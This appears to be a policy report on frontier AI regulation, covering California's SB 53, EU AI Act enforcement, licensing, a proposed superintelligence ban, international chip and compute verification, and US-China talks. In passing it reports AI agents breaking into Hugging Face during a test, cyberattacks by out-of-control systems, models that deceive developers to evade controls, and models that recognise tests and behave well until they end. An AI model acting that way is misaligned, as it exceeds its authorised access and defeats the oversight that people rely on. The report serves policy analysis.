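SB 53 defines an incident much more narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a company that has signed the Code discovers that someone has copied its best model, it must tell the AI Office within five days. If nobody has been hurt yet, it has no clear duty to tell California, although a warning is most useful at that stage.

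Employees may know about a danger long before officials do. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential tool for contacting the AI Office. But the directive works through member states' laws, so an engineer dismissed in San Francisco would probably have to rely on Californian law. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's general labour law protects workers in any industry who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

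None of the three laws requires regular outside audits of whether a developer keeps its promises. California's legislature removed an audit duty from SB 53 shortly before passing it. The Code comes closest, because signatories must have independent evaluators test their models. A company is exempt if its model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. These evaluators can find out whether a model will help with nerve gas, but an audit would also check whether the company ran the tests it promised and who had access to the weights.

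### The EU's enforcement ladder

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on model providers since 2 August 2026, through the AI Office. Its powers are designed to escalate:

1. It requests documents or information, and must state the purpose, the legal basis and the deadline.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it evaluates the model. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including the source code.
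3. It requests corrective measures. These can include stronger safeguards if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk.
4. It asks the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act intentionally or negligently, giving misleading answers, refusing access or failing to take a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, whereas the maximum for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

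Before fining a company, the Commission must tell it the preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Even a recall is a request under the European Commission's *Article 93*, so a company determined to keep selling a dangerous model might treat the fine as a business expense. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the same article lets the Commission make them binding and close the matter.

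The European Commission calls informal technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice", and it can use its formal powers if the discussions are not enough. A cooperative company may fix a problem sooner this way than after months of legal argument. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the discussions have changed anything.

Formal enforcement could take years, judging by the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times in that period, so few people would still be using the model by the time of the decision. Quick restrictions on a dangerous model would therefore protect the public better than a large fine years later.

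### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it asked AI developers for information about their safety practices. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, which placed them in that week. Mätzler, whose law firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

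More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about protecting their models from theft, giving outside evaluators access and monitoring how people use the models. Virkkunen did not name these developers or say how many there were, and explained that officials had already been in close contact with others. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) links requests to dozens of companies with a series of safety incidents, but that count comes from the copyright questions.

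In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that officials had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed in October closely match those she listed in August, so some of the October reports may describe the earlier requests.

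In November the Commission put more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

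The Commission had thus publicly used only the first of its enforcement steps, although its spokesman Thomas Regnier had already mentioned the last. He said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### What officials have to take on trust

Most of what a regulator knows about a model comes from its developer. The developer calculates the training compute, chooses most of the tests, sets the acceptable level of risk and reports the results. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, objects that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

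That capacity is small. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The scientific panel adds 60 independent experts, but they advise the AI Office and do not work there full time.

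Thirty-six people cannot repeat every company's tests, but they may not need to. If they check a few important claims thoroughly, and companies cannot predict which ones, every company has a reason to be accurate about all of them. Complaints can help officials choose which claims to check. The AI Office accepts them from whistleblowers and, through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), from companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies may notice a change in the underlying model before officials do, for example when a medical chatbot suddenly starts giving dangerous answers.

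A developer can also report honestly on weak precautions. Suppose one Californian developer promises to delay releasing any model that gives novices substantial help with a pathogen, while another promises only that senior managers will discuss such a result. If both release such a model, the first has broken its framework and therefore SB 53, but the second may have complied. The law could therefore encourage developers to make vague promises. Publishing the frameworks discourages this somewhat, because journalists, customers and competitors can compare them. The EU's AI Act is stronger here because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk whatever they promise in their own frameworks.

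California has less power than the EU to investigate incidents. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, cannot demand access to a model and test it, whereas the EU's AI Office can.

### Models that stay inside the company

Many duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market. The developer's own staff may use the model before then, and sometimes it is never released, to write code, analyse data or design the next model. An unreleased model can still be stolen or cause harm outside the company, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

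The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the agents' attacks. The European Commission interprets "on the market" fairly broadly. It includes a model that a company uses for internal processes if those processes are essential to a product or service for others, or affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also notes that an exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk.

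Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that the EU AI Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, or once people in the EU use the system's output, even if those people are the company's own employees.

Whether the Act applies to an unreleased coding agent at a San Francisco laboratory may depend on who uses the agent and for what. If it maintains a chatbot that Europeans use, the Commission has a good argument that the Act applies. If engineers in Paris work with the agent every day, the Commission has a weaker but reasonable argument. If only the San Francisco staff use it, and only to develop the next model, the agent has little connection with Europe and the company can call the work research. Yet a flaw or hidden bias in that agent could pass into every later model it helps build.

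The Code reduces this gap, because signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. This helps only if the company plans to eventually sell the model in Europe.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its own models, including the possibility that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. But the public report on a model is not due until release, so a company could use a powerful model internally for a year without publishing a report.

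The best remedy would be to start the main duties when employees first use a model for real work, whether or not the company plans to sell it. Testing would be hard to distinguish from real work, and companies would exploit any vagueness. Internal use would still be a better trigger than release, because a developer that finds its model too dangerous to sell may be the one that most needs supervision.

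### Licensing developers

Under the present laws, a company may release a model unless an authority intervenes. Licensing would require the company to get the authority's approval first. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed licences for deploying frontier models and, more tentatively, for training them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate the same year.

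A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create something close to a licence for developers, who could not release an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act would license outside verifiers rather than developers.

The main argument for licensing is that a fine is of little use after an irreversible disaster. Governments already make drug companies and aircraft manufacturers prove their products are safe before selling them, partly because patients and passengers cannot judge safety for themselves. Licensing would also make the developer produce the evidence of safety, which matters when the regulator has only 36 evaluators. A licence that covered training or internal use would apply even to models that a company never releases.

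Critics reply that nobody has a test that reliably separates safe models from dangerous ones. If 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but also fails 10% of the safe ones, the authority would refuse four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones, and would license one dangerous model. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a refusal does. If it delays a safe model by three months while the developer does more tests, that may be justified to prevent a biological attack, but it would be far out of proportion to preventing a few more cases of fraud.

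Licensing might also protect large companies from competition, because they can pay for lawyers and withstand delays, and may gain influence over the agency that issues the licences. Supporters answer that a high compute threshold would exempt all but a few rich developers. That is a sound reply today, but as training becomes more efficient, the agency would have to lower the threshold, and smaller companies and academic laboratories would then need licences too.

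A regulator can ask a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall millions of downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Its last good opportunity to act is before the weights are published. The case for requiring a licence is therefore strongest for open-weight models that could help with biological weapons, and much weaker for a general licence covering every harm a model might cause.

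### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). It had not become law by early December.

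Licensing depends on evaluators being able to recognise a safe system. Supporters of a ban doubt that they could do this for superintelligence, because a system more capable than its evaluators might recognise that it was being tested, as some current models can, and behave well until the test ended. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. On this view, banning precursors makes sense because a ban that took effect only once superintelligence existed could come too late.

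But a precursor is hard to define. The objection in Reason's headline is that a trait that might lead to superintelligence may already be present in ordinary products. For example, if a law treated the ability to write software for training AI as a precursor, it would cover coding agents that many programmers use every day. Legislators could ban a trait only above a measured level, but that would require reliable tests, which licensing also lacks.

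Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This ban has a clearer target, though developers already use models to write code and plan experiments. A law could require a person to approve every important change to a new model. A company might then have staff approve changes without fully reading them, so the law would also have to define a proper review.

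A pause would also delay benefits, such as better medical research. Supporters can reply that existing models and specialised systems would remain useful, which is persuasive for a ban limited to superintelligence but less so for a pause on all advanced development. The other serious objection is that developers elsewhere would continue. An American ban would have a large immediate effect because most leading developers are in the United States, but the effect would last only until foreign developers caught up. A ban with lasting effect would therefore need an agreement with at least China, and a way for each country to check the other's compliance.

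## International limits on dangerous AI development

A joint limit on AI development can last only if each state has evidence that the others are complying. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes four institutions that could supply this evidence and put states that stay outside the agreement at a disadvantage. Belfield modelled the scheme largely on the rules for nuclear energy.

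| Institution | Main task | What it supplies to the next |
|---|---|---|
| National rules | Make companies report and assess very large training runs | Records that an outside agency can check |
| International AI Agency | Set common standards and monitor whether countries meet them | A finding on which countries comply |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Keep advanced chips from countries that don't comply | A reason to join, and control over who can build a large data centre |
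| Allied joint project | Train frontier models at a few heavily guarded sites | Fewer places to monitor |

### From national rules to a joint project

Under Belfield's national rules, a company would notify its government before starting a training run above a compute threshold. As models grow more dangerous, the company would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power stations already submit safety cases. Eventually, the company might need the regulator's approval before each run and again before releasing the finished model.

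The company would also have to guard the model's weights more closely. RAND, a research organisation, defines five levels of protection. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, while the top levels are meant to stop states. No company met level 3 when Belfield was writing. Owners of the largest data centres would report how their chips were being used, so that auditors could look for undeclared training runs. A company that refused these requirements could not get enough chips to train a frontier model.

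Only part of this foundation exists. The European Union requires notification during training, but neither the EU nor any American state requires approval. Belfield hoped to build on the federal notification duty in President Biden's executive order, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

With national rules alone, governments would not know whether others enforced theirs. The International AI Agency is meant to give them a way to find out. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would write standards, monitor compliance and help countries use the technology. Without that help, a country with no frontier developer would have little reason to join. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of existing cooperation. If government AI institutes agree on the best way to test for a danger, and each government writes that test into its own rules, the test becomes in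 effect an international standard. The agency could then check whether companies kept their promises, try out remote monitoring and finally inspect data centres. The IAEA's safeguards also started small, covering only research reactors and small power reactors.

A rival design, published by Robert Trager and colleagues in 2023, would certify countries and leave them to supervise their own companies, roughly as international aviation does. This design is less intrusive than sending foreign inspectors into data centres, but it relies on national regulators to be honest about companies that their own governments may regard as national champions.

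The Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would help enforce the agency's findings by barring countries without certified national rules from importing the most advanced chips. Participants would first give each chip a unique identity and list it in a registry. They would then track every change of ownership, audit chips at random and perhaps add security features to the chips. A country that stopped complying would keep the chips it already had, so the penalty would take effect gradually as those chips became outdated.

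The last institution is a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies to train frontier models together. It would start with a pilot and attract more investment if the pilot went well. Later it would absorb the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that such a project could be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than separate giant projects run by technology companies or single states. It would also be easier to monitor. But a rival excluded from it might see a military alliance controlling the world's most powerful AI project, and speed up its own.

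### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Politicians, academics and companies proposed an "IAEA for AI" in 2023. Critics soon attacked the comparison, pointing out that governments agreed about the nuclear danger when the IAEA began in 1957 but do not agree about the danger from AI. Belfield replies that tests of frontier models can produce the missing evidence of that danger, so a monitoring system can begin before everyone is convinced.

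Critics also objected that AI is software, while uranium is a physical material. Belfield answers that training requires physical equipment, even if the finished model is software. If past trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts of power. Many steps in the AI supply chain also have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

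This approach works well for training but not for controlling the finished model. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and seal it in a container, so they can tell if some is stolen. A thief can copy a model's weights in minutes and leave the original in place. An agreement on AI therefore has to catch a dangerous training run before it ends and then keep the weights secret.

Nuclear material has fairly few civilian uses, mostly in reactors and hospitals. AI chips have far more, so inspectors can't treat possession as suspicious in itself and have to find out what the chips are being used for.

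### A wider set of institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* first identifies the tasks that need doing, then groups them under four possible bodies. It does not propose a chip treaty to link those bodies.

| Job | Body in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* | Part of Belfield's scheme | Nearest equivalent in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the evidence | Commission on Frontier AI | Government tests and summits | The AI Safety Report and the UN panel |
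| Set safety standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | International AI Agency | Standards bodies and the institutes' network |
| Monitor compliance | Possibly the same organization | International AI Agency | None |
| Control chips and other inputs | Possibly the same organization | Secure Chips Agreement | National export controls |
| Develop and share frontier models | Frontier AI Collaborative | Allied joint project | None |
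| Make AI safer through research | AI Safety Project | No separate body | Research by national institutes |

The two plans differ most over who would share in frontier AI. The Collaborative resembles Gavi, an alliance that brings vaccines to poorer countries, and its main purpose is to help societies that the market neglects. Belfield's joint project is mainly about security and leaves the sharing of benefits largely to the agency.

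*International Institutions for Advanced AI* is also more doubtful about monitoring, which it expects to be very difficult between rival powers. It considers monitoring more feasible where rivalries are smaller, though even great powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced AI. Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board, which would evaluate models, belongs with the standard-setters and would not fill the two emptiest rows of the table.

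### Red lines and halts

Belfield's agency would let frontier development continue under supervision, but other proposals would forbid some of it by setting red lines, which are limits that nobody may cross for any reason. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing proposed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December.

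Most of these red lines concern behaviour, so an inspector needs a test that reveals it, whereas a halt on training needs only a limit on compute. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence an extreme danger, published a draft agreement that would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. States would also monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. The draft is easier to interpret than a ban on "seeking power", but it would stop many harmless models and require inspectors to watch an enormous number of small sites.

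In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a limit based on pretraining loss instead of chips. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before later training turns it into an assistant. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The advantage over a compute threshold is that the limit would still cover the same model if somebody found a way to train it with fewer chips.

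Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures but noted that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. A developer could stop pretraining at the agreed loss and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much more capable.

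Developers could also cheat a limit on pre-training loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that someone could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear to be within the limit. They support a loss limit as part of a larger set of restrictions but think other ways of slowing development would work better. The proposal is also for companies, and would not bind a developer or government that declined to take part.

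### How states could check one another

Whatever the limit, states need some way to detect a violation. The main methods answer different questions.

| Method | What it can prove | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a state or company says it is doing | Anything it hides |
| Chip registry | How many listed chips each owner should have | Unlisted or smuggled chips, and how anyone uses the listed ones |
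| Data-centre inspection | Which chips are at a site on a given day | Secret sites, and most of what the chips did before the visit |
| Checks on computation | Whether a chip's activity matches its owner's account | Chips outside the system or with broken security features |

Declarations of large training runs are useful even from states that might lie. Once a government has listed its runs, any other large run is a clear breach that the government can't explain away as a misunderstanding. Inspectors can also compare the list with chip sales and electricity use.

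A registry of advanced chips works best if it begins at the factory, since few plants make them. Participants would record each chip when it left the plant and whenever it changed hands. An auditor could then ask an owner to show chips chosen at random. Owners would also have to keep evidence of the chips they discarded, because a missing chip may have either failed or been smuggled. Chips sold before the registry began would be harder to trace, and a state that makes its own chips might not report them.

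Inspectors at a data centre can count the chips, check for tampering and see how the chips are connected. A large training run usually needs very fast connections between chips, which a site used only to answer users' questions may not have. But inspecting only declared sites can create false confidence. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting the facilities it had declared. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity. An AI agency would likewise need satellite images, power records and tips from insiders to find undeclared sites.

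An auditor could check what chips are computing by sending a cryptographic challenge to some of them at random. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would fail to answer in time. Belfield takes this idea from the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, and it has the advantage that the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. Shavit also proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would later have to produce a training record, and an inspector could repeat short parts of it to see whether the snapshots match. This could show that a run followed the rules without an inspector watching it for three months. But it requires chips that their owners cannot secretly modify, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that such tools were not yet good enough.

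### How many chips a secret run needs

A calculation shows how large a hidden project would have to be. The number of chips is the total compute divided by the useful speed of each chip and the length of the run. Suppose a state wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

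If each chip and its share of the cooling need about 1.4 kilowatts, the site uses about 45 megawatts. Its power lines and cooling equipment would be hard to hide from satellites. With 3,200 chips, the same run would take 900 days, or about two and a half years, which gives inspectors much more time to find it.

If developers find a method that achieves the same ability with a tenth of the compute, the state could finish the run in 90 days with about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, at a site that looks like many ordinary data centres. The run would also fall below a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

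Random checks suffer as well. Imagine that the country has a million registered chips and that inspectors examine 100 of them, with a method that always recognises a chip used for the secret run. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.032)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

for the original run but only about 27% for the efficient one. Inspectors would need to examine about 1,000 chips to restore the original odds. That may still be practical if they can do it remotely, so better methods make cheating easier without making verification hopeless.

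The pace of these gains is uncertain. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls tenfold about every two years. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested methods and data from 2019 to 2025 on small models. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient in six years, or tenfold about every three and a half years. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the run in the example, so the figures may not apply to frontier models.

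### Whether chips are still the bottleneck

Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on more computing power, and concedes that the scheme makes much less sense if it doesn't. Two pieces of evidence from November 2026 conflict on this point.

The American evaluation organisation METR examined loss figures for 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If better methods explain most of the faster fall, limits on chips will soon become much less effective. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee as saying that efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI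 research.

gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of delayed research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. If so, part of the sudden drop came from using more chips, as Belfield would expect, and the new pace may not last. gw does not claim to have proved this. Other measures of ability also lack the sharp break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation for this difference is that models vary in how well they use a long answer.

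The evidence from China favours Belfield's assumption. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, so the gap comes from a shortage of chips.

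A site with 7% of a larger site's computing capacity could repeat the larger site's present work after a fourteenfold gain in efficiency, which would take a little over two years if efficiency rose tenfold every two years. The larger site would have advanced by then, which matters in military competition. It matters less for biological weapons, because a model that can help kill a million people is just as dangerous when it is two years behind the leading one. Chip controls can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by perhaps a few years, and countries that base an agreement on them have to use that time to prepare other defences.

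### Objections to a binding agreement

Rivalry is the most obvious obstacle. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that in late September 2026 Trump said he did not want to govern AI together with President Xi Jinping because it would hurt American companies. A government that expects to win a race has little reason to stop it. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles in the 1970s, while competing almost everywhere else, after each concluded that it could not win outright and that an unlimited race was dangerous. Evidence that nobody can control the most powerful models would make an AI agreement easier to reach in the same way, because a country would gain nothing by being the first to build a model it could not control.

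Inspection also risks exposing secrets, which is a problem even for a trusted evaluator. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic is unlikely to show Chinese inspectors more. However, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the company had made deletions. An international agency could likewise see confidential evidence and publish only a finding, though states would have to trust its staff. Challenges that show whether a chip is busy without revealing what it is computing would reduce the need for that trust.

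Countries without a chip industry have reason to fear domination. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a few exporters would withhold chips that every other country needs, and one of those exporters would also lead the largest AI project. To address this, Belfield proposes that an international agency, rather than the exporters, certify countries and that everyone share in the benefits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons, and many of those states still complain that the nuclear powers kept theirs. A chip agreement would be fairer if exporters had to supply every certified country, including rivals.

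That condition would also make the agreement work better. If the United States denies China its best chips however strict China's AI rules are, China gains no chips by accepting inspections. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best American AI chip China can buy under licence is NVIDIA's second-tier H200, and Chinese companies have ordered few while the country develops its own. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If they catch up, exporters will lose their main way to persuade China.

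Enforcement may be the weakest part of international limits on AI development. The IAEA can report a violation of nuclear safeguards to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A chip agreement would be easier to enforce in one respect, because exporters could stop shipments without a UN vote. This could put strong pressure on a medium-sized country that imports its chips but much less on China, and no agency could force the United States to restrain itself.

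### Export controls or deterrence instead

Some governments prefer export controls on chips to an international agreement. Export controls need the cooperation of only a few suppliers, can begin at once and do not depend on a rival's honesty. The gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 suggests that they work, though China's difficulty in making its own chips has several causes. Governments also have to update the controls as buyers find ways around them. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened access to advanced chips again, this time including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

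However, export controls don't prevent accidents in the exporting country. An American company can still train a model it can't control, and the pressure to stay ahead may make it less careful. Export controls are a reasonable way to slow a rival, but they are a poor substitute for limits that apply to everyone.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival approached overwhelming AI superiority, perhaps first by cyberattack and in the extreme by bombing the data centre. If every state expects this, none should try for dominance. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

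Threatening to attack a rival's dangerous AI projects requires no treaty and little trust, and may describe how governments would behave anyway. But nuclear deterrence works partly because an attack is unmistakable, whereas a dangerous training run looks much like an ordinary one, and progress may come from a better method that satellites cannot detect. A state could therefore start a war over a harmless system, or wait until it is too late to stop a dangerous one. Declarations and inspections would make deterrence safer by giving both sides better information about the projects they are threatening.

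### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China have so far discussed warnings and general principles but have not agreed to limit development. Bessent proposed an AI incident reporting system to Chinese officials in New York in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not part of the talks.

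Trump and Xi accepted the idea when they met in Washington later that month. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also promised to speed up work on communication in military crises (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, but the American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". An agreement to limit superintelligence in the usual sense would first have to define the word.

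On 10 November Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he warned against illusions about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials would need to know whether the incident was serious enough to report and whom to call.

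Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip restrictions. Trump said afterwards that they both wanted "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

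The most definite result was an agreement between Trump and Xi, reported by Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In 2024, Biden and Xi had said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers many more decisions, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how it would work. An officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds would count as involved, and outsiders could not verify even that level of involvement.

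Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Sharing test methods could gradually give both countries a common way to recognise a dangerous model, which any later limit would require. The chip agreement central to Belfield's scheme is much further away, because the US government treats access to chips as a way to stay ahead of China and has not offered it in exchange for safety rules.

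## How the tiers exchange information and where they fail

The exchange of test methods that Washington and Beijing are discussing is one of several links that could help the separate tiers work together. Companies can send incident reports and test results to national and international bodies, and those bodies can send back standards and warnings. Countries can also spread their rules through trade and accept one another's tests. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, several of these links failed and others did not yet exist.

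### Reports upward and warnings downward

National regulators need to pass incident reports to an international body because one country sees too few cases. If a fault in a popular model causes one accident a year in each of 30 countries, a body that receives all 30 reports can see a pattern that no single regulator would. It can then warn regulators and companies, and standards bodies can add a test for the fault. Sharing test results helps in the same way, because an institute that finds a dangerous ability in one model can tell other institutes to look for it in later models.

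Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that some American states restrict what officials may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal models, although a threat to national security would be a federal matter. They also describe how European findings could reach the United States. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries outside the EU with which they have confidentiality agreements.

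Warnings can also do harm, since a description exact enough to help a developer fix a flaw may help an attacker use it. In software security, a researcher tells the maker privately and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days, when customers should have the repair. This compromise works fairly well for software, but less well for a model whose bad behaviour has no quick repair.

### How trade spreads rules

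The AI Act binds companies outside the EU if they offer AI systems in the EU or if organisations there use the output, as Gao (2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules through trade the Brussels effect. This effect depends on whether a company finds it cheaper to sell one version everywhere than to keep a separate one for Europe.

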